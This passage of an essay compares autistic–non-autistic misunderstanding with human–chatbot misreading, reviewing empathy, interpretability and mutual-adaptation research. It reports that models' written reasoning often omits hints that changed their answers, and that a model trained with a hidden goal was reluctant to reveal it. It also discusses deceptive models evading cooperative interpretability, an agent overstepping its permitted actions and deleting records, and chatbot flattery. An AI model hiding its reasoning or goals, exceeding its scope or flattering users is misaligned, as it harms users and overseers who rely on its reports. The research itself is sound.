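People who described themselves as empathic scored no better than anyone else. After their conversations, 87 per cent of participants said that they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the scoring models rated only 9 per cent as having done so effectively. Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy effect", in which people feel empathy but fail to express it. Expressing it can be taught quite quickly. After personal feedback from an AI coach, 21.6 per cent of participants improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9 per cent of those without coaching.

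Language models are questionable judges of empathy, so the researchers also asked 150 people to choose the more empathic of two conversations. When the two conversations' scores from the models differed by five points, people chose the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time, and when they differed by ten, 93 per cent. This suggests the scores reflect something people value. They also reflect a particular idea of good manners. Someone who responds to news of a death by describing their own loss may lose points for talking about themselves, though a friend might find it comforting. Nobody in these conversations was really suffering, so participants may have felt less than they reported.

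If the effect is real, it weakens any inference from unusual expression to a lack of empathy, including the one common in deficit accounts of autism. It also makes a chatbot's warmth seem like weaker evidence of empathy, since a person who feels a great deal can write a clumsy message and a model can write a polished one whether or not it feels anything. When Kumar and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, play the supporter, the models' replies scored highly but resembled one another much more closely than people's did.

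### Autistic people's trust in chatbots

Some autistic people find chatbots easier to deal with than people. *NeuroBridge* (2025) summarises a workplace study in which autistic people preferred language models to human colleagues for communication help, because the models were more convenient, neutral and private. This is probably the 2024 study by Jang and colleagues. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites that study for the finding that autistic employees relied on GPT-4-based agents to navigate workplace dynamics.

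These are good reasons to use a chatbot, but they don't show that its advice is right. Chatbots are also less neutral than they seem. In Haroon and colleagues' dialogues, GPT-4o usually blamed the direct speaker for a misunderstanding unless the prompt encouraged a different interpretation. A worker who asked a similar model why a meeting had gone badly might get the majority's view and mistake it for an impartial one.

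Ma and colleagues analysed 3,984 posts about autism and ChatGPT from Reddit, X and Tumblr, written between January 2023 and September 2025. Users described getting help with starting tasks, calming down and decoding ambiguous messages. One asked ChatGPT for help while overwhelmed at a public swimming pool and said the answer worked. Another liked not having to mask, because ChatGPT "won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly." That must be a relief, but it also means users can't judge from ChatGPT's response how a colleague would take the same reply.

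Several users felt that ChatGPT thought like them. One wrote that either ChatGPT was autistic or they were AI. These accounts support Camden's suggestion of an affinity more than the complaints on Reddit did, but the feeling may come partly from ChatGPT's tendency to agree. Another user reported convincing ChatGPT that it was autistic, or "autism-adjacent" in its own words. If users can talk ChatGPT into resembling them, almost anyone would find it familiar.

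This tendency to agree also makes it risky to ask ChatGPT about one's health or identity. One user said that a questionnaire ChatGPT wrote from diagnostic criteria had confirmed "without a shadow of a doubt" that they were autistic. They may well have been right, but ChatGPT's agreement should not have added much to their confidence. Other users made the same point and warned against using ChatGPT for diagnosis.

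Over-reliance can also develop when the help is good. One user found ChatGPT so useful for emails that they could no longer send one without it, and called the result the "ultimate masking", with algorithms talking to people through them. Ma and colleagues worry that constant help with planning and writing could weaken those skills, though social media posts can't show whether it does. Some users gave up ChatGPT on ethical grounds, including its environmental impact, which again shows that people can refuse a tool without doubting that it works.

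People who use AI to soften their messages also risk the disclosure penalty. An article from the University of Michigan describes two experiments in which more than 1,300 people judged the senders of messages such as an emailed apology. Participants judged senders more harshly when they knew AI had written the message, although most didn't suspect it unless told. An autistic employee may therefore have to choose between seeming blunt, hiding the AI's help and admitting to it.

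The posts Ma and colleagues studied come from people who chose to write about ChatGPT, so they can't show how common any of these experiences are. Only eight autistic people tested *TwIPS (2024)*, a texting app that used a language model to explain tone and suggest changes, though their response was favourable. These studies also don't measure whether autistic users' confidence in the advice matches its accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues' method could be adapted to measure this. Autistic and non-autistic people would read a chatbot's interpretations of real messages and estimate the chance that each was right. Researchers would then compare those estimates with how often the interpretations matched what the senders said they had meant.

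## Interpretability as translation between different concepts

The tenant could have calibrated trust in her chatbot without knowing how it works, much as people trust a lift. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A developer can record every number the model computes while it rewrites her letter, but working out what the numbers mean is hard. There may simply be too many of them. But the model may also sort the world into categories that people don't use and have no words for, and that mismatch would make interpretability partly a matter of translation.

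### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that humans and machines have different concepts. They suspect that even concepts the two seem to share, such as good code or positive sentiment, would differ on close inspection. One of their examples is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo went on to win. Presumably the program had detected some pattern in the position, but nobody has yet worked out what the general idea was.

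They think researchers also struggle to find the right level of detail. A full record of a network's calculations is exact but explains nothing, while a remark such as "it doesn't mind giving up pieces for a better position" is too vague to predict much. Researchers are also biased towards finding human-like things in models. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name encourages people to assume the unit responds to whatever they mean by sentiment.

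Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words that people and models can both use. Words that catch on, such as "doomscroll", tend to be specific enough to be informative and general enough to be useful. An unfamiliar label also reminds people that the concept may not be the one they have in mind. People can also combine a new word with existing ones, for example to ask for an answer that is short but still good in the model's sense.

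One objection is that models' concepts will converge on human ones as the models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models are on course to outperform people, which will widen the gap. But better performance doesn't guarantee stranger concepts, since a pocket calculator outperforms everyone at long division without having any. Another objection is that existing words can describe any concept, given enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but point out how awkward it would be to live without the word "house". That is a good argument for new words, but they have conceded that the old ones might be enough to understand AI, only slowly, so they defend a weaker claim than the one in their title.

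*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives the premise some independent support. The researchers studied a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. The deeper layers drive its better play, so the network seems to start from something like human ideas and move away from them. But human concepts may become harder to read just because the network has finished using them, so the result doesn't prove that alien concepts have replaced them.

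### How a model learns a new word

Before a language model does anything else with a word, it converts the word into a list of numbers called an embedding. To add a new word, researchers create a new embedding and put the word into ordinary requests, such as "Give me a ___ answer." They pair each request with one response that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't. Training then looks for the embedding *E* that minimises the average of

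*L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻)

Here *x* is the request, *y*⁺ is the response with the concept and *y*⁻ is the response without it. The loss *L* is small when the model strongly favours *y*⁺. Nothing else in the model changes, so it responds exactly as before to any request without the new word.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Gemma, a fairly small model from Google. When they asked for answers of 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000, Gemma never produced one of the right length. With a trained replacement for the word "ensure", it often did. Another new word was meant to convey variety. The researchers tested it by having Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Someone guessing at random would find the number within *n* guesses with probability

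1 − (8/9)ⁿ

That is 69 per cent after 10 guesses and over 99 per cent after 40. Gemma kept guessing 5 or 7, and had only about a 20 per cent chance even after 100 guesses. The new word greatly improved its chances.

These experiments show that a new word can control a model, but it is less clear whether the word taught the model a concept. Only the embedding changed, so Gemma must already have had everything else it needed to write a long answer. The word may have named something that Gemma had no name for, or it may just have triggered an ability that the ordinary request didn't, as a reminder did for some models in the story about mouldy crisps.

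Hewitt and colleagues also tried to learn a concept from the model. They had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word on the difference between those it scored highest and lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but it refused to give a recipe when they asked for one that was extremely not good. On average, Gemma scored the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. This suggests that Gemma gives higher scores to rich language and lower scores to refusals, but the researchers could probably have found that out by reading the answers it scored highest and lowest.

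### Asking the model what a word means

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 on new words for seven simple concepts, including flattering answers, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, the words closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples, although the word for long answers closed only 36 per cent.

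They then asked Gemma what the words meant. Gemma had never been given a definition of any of them, but it described the word for wrong answers as signalling "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers tested these descriptions by substituting them for the new words in requests and checking whether Gemma behaved the same way. Full descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, and Gemma's most common one-word synonyms closed 25 per cent.

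This is a good test because it judges a model's description by its effects, not by how convincing people find it. But the 83 per cent overstates how well Gemma can describe its own behaviour. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the full descriptions from Gemma's answers to a dozen questions, and some of those answers displayed the behaviour as well as describing it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with a word that made Gemma overuse "like". In such cases Gemini was partly describing behaviour it observed in Gemma's answers.

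Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 per cent of the way to the length of the training examples. Its tiramisu recipe ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that seems unrelated to a human reader but has the same effect on models.

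If that is right, it is a small piece of direct evidence for a mismatch in vocabulary. But the researchers relied on their own sense that "lack" has little to do with brevity. They could test this by asking people for a "lack" answer and counting the sentences, and some people would probably guess that it meant a short one. Gemma and Gemini also both come from Google, so their agreement can't show that models in general treat "lack" as a synonym for brevity.

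New words helped most when the concept was whether Gemini would assign a higher probability to an answer than to a reference answer, which people can't judge at all. Gemma produced these higher-probability answers 67 per cent of the time when the request used the new word, but only 28 per cent when it contained five examples instead. The examples worked better for short answers, a concept that people and models already share, with a success rate of 92 per cent compared with 74 per cent for the new word.

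### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people a machine's concepts without inventing words for them. They used AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself rather than from human games. Its concepts of chess therefore had more chance to differ from people's than a language model's concepts of letters do.

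AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers, and it chooses moves by exploring how the game might continue. Schut and colleagues compared continuations it preferred with worse ones it had rejected. They looked for a pattern of weights, *v*, that gave a higher total to positions on the preferred line (*z*⁺) than to the corresponding positions on the rejected one (*z*⁻):

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

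Many patterns can meet this condition, so the researchers chose one that used as few of the numbers as possible. Each pattern chosen this way was a candidate concept. The method doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the concept is about.

Most candidates would be no use to a person, so the researchers filtered them. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether this student chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. They tested for novelty by comparing how accurately they could rebuild the concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and counted it as new if AlphaZero's games gave the better match.

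They then taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had held a world championship title of some kind. The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then saw the moves AlphaZero preferred in those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often after the teaching than before.

This is encouraging because it suggests that experts can learn some machine concepts from examples alone. But all four grandmasters received the teaching, so we can't tell how much they would have improved just from practice. They might also have learned something cruder than the concepts, such as that the right answer in these puzzles tends to be surprising. A comparison group that saw AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would help rule that out. And because the researchers discarded whatever their student network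 couldn't learn, the result is weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

### A human explanation of an unfamiliar method

A language model can describe itself in words, which AlphaZero can't. But it learned those words from people, so its description may fit people better than it fits the model.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. A pupil using the schoolbook method would add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. In Claude, one path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out its last digit, and the two then combine without any carrying. If the rough estimate is 92, for example, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, which is correct. This procedure gives the right answer whenever the estimate is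 off by less than five.

When someone asks Claude how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, it describes carrying the 1. That method works, but it isn't the one the model used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without them.

Other models also seem to add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points along a spiral, and proposed that they add by rotation, like the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten marks, a hand that moves six marks from zero and then nine more ends at five, the last digit of 36 + 59.

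People also explain themselves badly. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) point out that native speakers produce fluent sentences but struggle to teach anyone the rules behind them. Among people this usually does little harm, because a listener who speaks the same language has picked up the same rules and doesn't depend on the explanation. The mismatch account is most convincing in cases like Claude's description of carrying, where the listener doesn't share Claude's method. The listener will expect Claude to make the mistakes that people make when they carry, such as forgetting the 1, and may be surprised by the ones it actually makes.

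### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which sometimes avoids the problem. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched what Anthropic found inside it, including an intermediate step for the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to produce steps that would lead to that answer.

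Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often written reasoning leaves out such influences. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. These models are well over a year old, and the reasoning of later ones may mention hints more often. Even so, written reasoning is best treated as useful but incomplete evidence of how a model reached its answer.

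Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues offer a possible reason why some of what happens inside a model never reaches its explanations in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They borrow the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience, where it means the small part of brain activity that a person can report and deliberately reason with. To look for something similar in Claude, they built a tool called the Jacobian lens. The lens measures how each internal state affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts, to identify the concepts the model is ready to put into words (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026).

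Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of states the J-space. The model can use a concept in the J-space for many purposes. Once "France" is active, for example, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. But most processing happens outside the J-space. When the researchers blocked it, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost the ability to do more demanding tasks.

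If Claude's method of addition also lies outside the J-space, Claude may be no more able to report it than people are to report how they keep their balance. Its description of carrying the 1 would then be a guess based on how people add. The lens picks out internal states by the words they lead to, so it should be least helpful with concepts that have no word, a limit that matters for Hewitt and colleagues' argument.

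*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses what the finding means for consciousness, which is a separate question from whether people can understand the model. The two neuroscientists exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the Anthropic researchers during the work, and the report changed partly in response, so their commentary is well informed but not an independent replication.

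### A model that helps people understand it

Kim and colleagues propose "agentic interpretability", in which a model actively helps someone understand it through conversation. Like a good teacher, the model has to form a picture of what the person knows and where they are confused. The person in turn forms a better picture of the model. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals without its help.

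This proposal probably comes closer than any other in AI research to treating misunderstanding as mutual. Kim and colleagues mostly illustrate it with imagined cases. A model might tell a developer that it understands a piece of software poorly and ask for the documentation. A version of AlphaZero that could talk might work out that a player understands sacrifices but not slow positional play, then set puzzles at the edge of the player's ability.

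They suggest judging such teaching by whether the person can predict what the model will do in new cases. This is a better standard than whether the person feels they understand the model. But it is hard to apply, because people bring different knowledge and ask different questions, so every conversation differs, and because the person's replies are part of the method being tested.

A more serious worry is that the model's help may mislead. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach depends on a cooperative model and may be the wrong tool for detecting a deceptive one. An honest model can also mislead, since it often lacks accurate information about why it behaves as it does. Information about the user could even make this worse. For example, if a model has evidence that a user knows schoolbook arithmetic, it has good reason to explain its addition in terms of carrying. The user would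 follow the explanation easily and come away with a clearer but false idea of how the model adds.

*Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses a similar phrase, but it aims to develop statistical models that AI agents can read easily. It leaves open how well people could read them. Such models might be very useful, but they would help an AI agent understand a statistical model, while people relied on the agent's summary.

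### Opening one of the two minds

Kim and colleagues propose addressing deception with "open-model surgery". Researchers would question a model while altering its internal states, much as surgeons talk to patients during some brain operations to find out which areas matter. A deceptive model would have to keep its account consistent with evidence it didn't control.

Researchers can check their interpretation of a language model by changing the internal activity they think they have understood. Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located and found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas. When the researchers replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is much better evidence that Claude used Texas as a step than a written statement from Claude would be. People can't check an ordinary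 misunderstanding with each other this way. Maya can't look inside Tom's head to see whether "That is wrong" was hostile. She can ask him, but she has to interpret his answer too.

Inspection can also correct researchers' expectations. The Anthropic team set out to show that Claude doesn't plan ahead when it writes rhyming verse. They found it had chosen "rabbit" as a rhyme before starting the line, and when they suppressed that word, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In another experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal. It was reluctant to reveal the goal when they asked, but they found signs of it inside the model.

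Researchers still have to translate, because they name what they find, and the label "Texas" could mislead them in the same way as "sentiment neuron". Swapping the activity for California's confirms that it functions as Texas in this one question, but the model's idea of Texas may differ from the researchers' in other questions. In 2025 the method also captured only a fraction of what happened inside the model, some of what it showed may have come from the tools themselves, and understanding the result took hours even for prompts of a few dozen words.

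Inspection also works in only one direction, and most users can't do it. Neither the tenant nor her chatbot can look inside the other, but the company's researchers could look inside the model. They might find that the model had represented her wish to keep the blunt sentence and smoothed it anyway, which would suggest its training was the cause. Or they might find no sign that it distinguished a deliberately blunt sentence from a badly written one. A clearer request might then still keep the sentence in her letter, but the model would lack a concept she takes for granted.

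## Who should adapt to whom

When a chatbot softens a tenant's blunt letter, she can only reword her request, while the company that makes the chatbot can retrain it if its researchers find out why it does this. The conclusion that both sides should share the work of repairing misunderstandings therefore has to cover three parties, the company, the chatbot's users and the chatbot itself. They differ in what they can change and in what anyone owes them.

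### Respect and the burden so far

Autistic and non-autistic people deserve equal respect, so both have reason to adapt to each other. Non-autistic people have reason to adapt more, because autistic people have done most of the adjusting so far. Chapple, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the Double Empathy Problem Within Pairs of Autistic and Non-autistic Adults*, report that their autistic participants regularly had to change how they communicated to get along with non-autistic people. The study had only four autistic participants, but Milton describes the same imbalance.

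Neither fact gives a chatbot much of a claim that people should adapt to it. It may have no point of view for anyone to respect. Training changes a vast number of numerical values inside language models to suit people, so in a sense the models have done nearly all the adjusting. But adjusting is a burden only for someone who minds it or pays for it, and here the company pays. If researchers found good evidence that a model had interests, its maker might have to justify retraining it, but it would still be hard to see why the tenant should have to word her request differently.

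Users have a stronger claim to be accommodated than AI systems do, because they are people and some have already done a lot of adjusting, like the Reddit users who kept rewriting their prompts because ChatGPT's replies were too neurotypical. If humans in general were expected to adapt to AI, the people whom models misinterpret most would have to adapt the most. For example, an autistic employee who spends the day adapting to colleagues would then have to adapt at home to a chatbot trained largely on the writing of people like those colleagues.

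AI developers can change a model for every user at once, know more than users do about how they trained it, and earn money from it. These are ordinary reasons for making someone responsible for fixing misunderstandings, and they hold even when nobody is at fault.

But a repair that saves users time overall can still be unfair to some of them. Suppose the chatbot could ask everyone who wants a letter cleaned up whether to fix the spelling or rewrite the whole thing. Answering takes 5 seconds, and a wrong guess wastes 2 minutes of the user's time. Asking saves time overall if the chatbot would otherwise guess wrong for more than one user in 24. If it would guess wrong for only one in 50, users lose an average of 2.4 seconds without the question, so not asking is faster overall. However, the chatbot may guess wrong for the same people every time. The company could then unintentionally leave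 a minority to do all the adjusting. A setting that those users fill in once would spare them this, with almost no inconvenience to anyone else.

Users sometimes have a duty to adapt, but they owe it to other people. A housing adviser who uses a chatbot to write letters for tenants should learn what it gets wrong, for the same reason she should keep up with housing law. The tenant writing on her own behalf has only practical reasons to adapt. Asking the chatbot to correct only the spelling is quick and may well work today, whereas a better model could take months.

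### Two accounts of mutual adjustment

*Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication* (Wang and Goel, 2024) describes how a person and an AI system can correct their views of each other as they talk. Its framework has three elements. Interpretation is what each party thinks is on the other's mind, feedback is what each does or writes as a result, and mutuality means that each party's feedback shapes the other's next interpretation. One party can also interpret the other's interpretation, as when the tenant forms a view of what the chatbot thinks she wants.

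Wang and Goel divide the process into stages, which fit the tenant's letter quite well:

| Stage | What would have worked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Construction: the AI system interprets the user | The chatbot infers that she may want only the spelling fixed | It infers that she wants a formal letter |
| Recognition: the user works out how the system has interpreted her | She sees that it took "clean up" to mean "make formal", and tells it to change only the spelling | She sees that the draft is wrong, but repeats the phrase that caused the trouble |
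| Revision: the system updates its interpretation and tells her so | It replies that it will leave the boiler sentence as she wrote it | It apologises, and she takes this as a sign that it has understood |

The last stage is the most useful part of the framework. Wang and Goel think it is crucial for the system to communicate its revised interpretation, because otherwise the user can't tell whether it has made one. An apology doesn't communicate that interpretation. If the chatbot had told the tenant what it would now leave alone, she could have checked its interpretation before reading the second draft.

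In one of Wang and Goel's studies, an AI teaching assistant answered questions on a class forum for 10 weeks, in a course with about 376 students. The researchers could partly predict how human-like, intelligent and likeable students found it from the wording of the students' questions. Wordier questions went with lower ratings, and more readable ones with higher ratings. Wang and Goel suggest that a system could use such cues to detect when users have the wrong idea of it and help them form a better one. But it could also use them just to become more likeable, which would make it harder for users to calibrate their trust.

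Their other study bears more directly on who should adapt. They interviewed 20 students and surveyed another 198, showing them personality descriptions of themselves that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made up the descriptions, and some were deliberately wrong. In the interviews, some students who received a wrong description thought there must be some truth in it, and some blamed themselves for the mistake. Telling such users that misunderstanding is mutual could encourage them to blame themselves even more for errors they can't fix. Milton also describes blame falling on the party with less power.

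In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting AI systems to act in line with human goals and values. In *Position* (2024), Shen and colleagues review more than 400 papers and argue that alignment should also include aligning humans with AI, which means supporting people and societies as they adapt to the technology. They find significant gaps in existing research, including on long-term interaction and mutual understanding.

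"Aligning humans with AI" is an unfortunate phrase because it suggests that people should conform to whatever companies build. The emphasis on support is more sensible. A short lesson on what a chatbot remembers between conversations would help a user pursue her own aims, but expecting her to give up blunt letters because chatbots handle formal ones better would not. AI systems should therefore fit human values because those values matter, whereas people should learn about AI systems only as far as doing so helps them or those they are responsible for. Neither framework settles how much each party should adapt, so we still need the moral premise to decide that.

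### Asking the majority to change

Most attempts to improve communication between autistic and non-autistic people train the autistic people. A few require some effort from the non-autistic people, and these give some idea of whether people will adapt to an unfamiliar partner.

Chapple and colleagues paired four autistic adults with four non-autistic adults and gave everyone the same task. All eight read John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, kept a diary about it, and then discussed it with their partners for an hour a week over four weeks. At first the non-autistic participants worried about dominating the discussions, while the autistic participants wanted more guidance. The pairs solved both problems by planning their discussions around the chapters and the diary questions.

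It didn't always go smoothly. When one autistic man told his partner how much the treatment of the dogs in the book had upset him, his partner talked about drowning his own rabbits, which the autistic man later described as disturbing. But by the end, all participants reported that they had come to see their partners as individuals. A year later, one non-autistic man wrote that he now stops to think before assuming that an unfamiliar opinion is wrong. The autistic man who had heard about the rabbits reported no improvement in his communication with non-autistic people elsewhere.

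Chapple and colleagues' study cannot establish their conclusion that the reading overcame the double empathy problem within these pairs. It had no comparison group, so four hours of conversation about another topic might have done as much. The participants had volunteered to meet someone from the other group, and nobody tested whether they had become better at judging what their partners thought. The method would also be hard to apply to AI. The pairs grew closer partly by telling each other about their own experiences of grief and racism, and a chatbot may have no such experiences to share.

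In NeuroWise, the practice tool built by Tang and colleagues, only the non-autistic person has to change. Users chat with Alex, a simulated autistic person who always has pizza on Friday nights. In the scenario, the user has come home with strong-smelling Thai food instead. A bar shows how stressed Alex is, and when a message makes the stress rise sharply, the tool explains what Alex might be experiencing and suggests what to write next.

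Fifteen non-autistic adults talked to Alex with NeuroWise's help, and another 15 did so without it. Before and after, they all rated their agreement with two statements on a seven-point scale, including that most communication problems would disappear if autistic people followed typical social rules. Average agreement fell by 0.63 points in the group with the tool and rose by 0.30 in the group without it. If that rise is real, a difficult conversation with no explanation can make people more ready to blame the other side.

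NeuroWise users also finished in fewer turns, with a median of 8 compared with 11. Tang and colleagues report this as 37 per cent fewer, but the reduction in medians is 27 per cent. Alex's stress at the end was about the same in both groups, so the shorter conversations seem to have done no harm. They don't prove better understanding, though, because some users may just have followed the suggestions.

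With 15 people in a group, a few unusual participants can shift the average considerably. The researchers also measured attitudes immediately after a session of about 20 minutes, using statements similar to what the tool had just taught. Perhaps the most serious limit is that users talked with Alex rather than with an autistic person. Alex ran on GPT-4o-mini, the model whose stories about autistic students treated the autistic person as the source of the problem. Users may therefore have learned to suit a model's portrayal of an autistic person. Tang and colleagues accept that future versions need autistic collaborators and real conversation partners.

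*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) describes a short online course that asks employees to adapt to their autistic colleagues. Nineteen people at a large American technology firm tried it. Five of 18 became more accepting of colleagues who correct their facts or offer unrequested advice, and one became less accepting. People, too, can know something about another mind without using it. After the course, everyone could recall what makes video calls stressful for autistic people, but only 11 of the 19 could recognise the likely sources of stress in a new situation.

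These trials are too small to show how well such training works, but chatbots could offer explanations like those in NeuroWise. The tenant could read in a note beside the draft that the chatbot had treated her request as one for a formal letter. The company would have to build this feature, while she would only have to read a sentence. Because models' descriptions of themselves are often inaccurate, the company would also have to check that the note matched what the chatbot had done.

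### Whether talk of difference excuses defects

A company would rather hear that its customers need to learn a new way of communicating than that its product is faulty. Critics may therefore object that "mismatch" is a euphemism for a defect and shifts the work of repair onto users. Whether they are right depends on the kind of failure.

The tenant's request to "clean up" the letter is a plausible example of a mismatch. The phrase can mean several things, and a human editor who didn't know her might also have rewritten the letter. Milton argues that no neutral standard exists for deciding who misunderstood whom, and his argument is somewhat persuasive here.

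That argument doesn't hold if the tenant asks for a court decision to support her complaint and the chatbot invents one, because whether a court made the decision is a matter of fact. A mismatch should shrink when both partners are of the same kind, but an invented case would be just as useless to a second copy of the chatbot. The tenant's reading of the citation does still involve a mismatch, because a person who gives a precise name and date has usually looked the case up. She therefore has good reason to check the citation, but the invention is a defect even if she doesn't.

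The stakes are higher with agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by taking actions themselves. Suppose a company's internal tests show that its new agent does not reliably keep to the actions its user has permitted. Some of these failures could begin as misread instructions. Someone who tells an agent to fix a website may not think to add that it should leave the customer database alone. But if the agent crossed clear limits, better-worded instructions are not an adequate remedy.

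Users can't do all the adapting, because an agent that exceeds its scope can harm people who never spoke to it. Customers whose records it deletes, for example, had no chance to learn how it interprets instructions. Only the agent's maker and whoever deploys it can protect them. Holding the agent back until it is reliable would rightly put the burden of the problem on the company.

So the objection succeeds against anyone who calls every failure a mismatch, but it doesn't show that mismatches are harmless or that users have to put up with them. A French kettle and a British socket may both work perfectly, but a shop that sells the kettle in Britain should supply a plug that fits. Similarly, even if the chatbot's reading of "clean up" suits most of its users, the company might still be responsible for fixing it for the tenant. Who should repair a failure is a separate question from whose fault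 it is, and depends mostly on who can repair it, how much effort or money that would take, and who would benefit.

### Whether the comparison demeans autistic people

Another objection is that the comparison insults autistic people, whom researchers have long likened to machines. That likeness is not part of the argument, but the comparison can still insult by association, because readers who often see "autism" and "AI" together may remember the pairing and forget the argument.

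Rizvi reviewed 142 papers on robots for autistic people, published between 2016 and 2022, and found that 122 aimed at diagnosis or treatment. In most of the 76 studies that used human-like robots, the robot acted as a mentor to the autistic person. Rizvi argues that this treats autistic people as lacking humanity and the robot as able to help them acquire it.

Few autistic people seem to have asked for robots to train them. *Love, Joy, and Autism Robots* (Hundt, Ohlson and colleagues, 2024) examined 12 reviews of research on these robots and compared the field's aims with a survey in which autistic people in Scotland ranked 25 research topics. Mental health and well-being came first, and treatments and interventions came 24th. The robots are most often used to train eye contact, which many autistic people find uncomfortable or painful.

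The association also affects how people build chatbots. For *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi and her colleagues interviewed 16 people who work on human-like AI. One found communication by text alone too robotic, although many autistic people prefer text because it is clearer and puts less pressure on them. Another thought humans differ from robots in being able to infer someone's inner state from subtle cues, a view close to the old claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. Twelve of the 16 thought their work would have no effect on how other people view human communication.

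A company that makes its chatbot more human-like may be adapting to only some humans. The interview study cites earlier findings that autistic people tend to prefer robots and chatbots that don't imitate people. And if "human-like" always means chatty, warm and expressive, people who are none of these begin to look less human. The study's recommendations include giving the communities affected by a system real power over its design, and building AI characters that communicate in a wider range of ways.

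Neurodivergent people's writing may also begin to be mistaken for AI output. Rizvi, who describes herself as neurodivergent, writes in the preface to her thesis that she has simplified her prose to sound more "human", because a detection tool might attribute it to AI. She doesn't report that anyone has accused her, so her account is evidence only that she changed how she writes out of fear. The interview study mentions in passing that false accusations of plagiarism fall disproportionately on marginalised communities.

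Some autistic people compare themselves to AI, like the user who wrote that either ChatGPT was autistic or they were AI. People can describe themselves however they like, but that doesn't justify a researcher in applying one person's joke about themselves to everyone with the same diagnosis.

Careful wording can avoid much of the harm:

| Wording to avoid | Better wording |
|---|---|
| AI systems are like autistic people | People and AI systems can misread each other in both directions, as autistic and non-autistic people can |
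| Neurodivergent minds, including AI | Autistic and non-autistic people on one side, AI systems on the other |
| The reply was robotic | The reply was literal, or repeated the question |
| The chatbot is mindblind | The chatbot did not use what the user had told it |
| Humans and AI must learn to accommodate each other | The company should change the default, and users can work around it until then |

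Literal replies and repetition are things that a developer can look for and change, whereas "robotic" mostly records that somebody didn't like the result.

Hundt and colleagues also tested for offensive wording by swapping the groups and rereading the sentence. They borrowed a mock diagnosis of "Neurotypical Spectrum Disorder", whose symptoms include a repetitive need for small talk, and considered designing a robot to treat it. They dropped the idea because they thought non-autistic readers might find it hurtful, and pointed out that autistic people routinely have to read such descriptions of themselves. Calling autistic people "machine-like" fails the same test, since few non-autistic readers would accept the term as a neutral description of themselves.

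It would also help to keep the term "double empathy" for people. "Two-way misreading" is accurate enough for humans and AI systems, and it lets writers avoid implying that a chatbot has feelings or borrowing a term that an autistic scholar introduced to defend autistic people. They can still credit Milton with the idea that misunderstanding may come from both sides.
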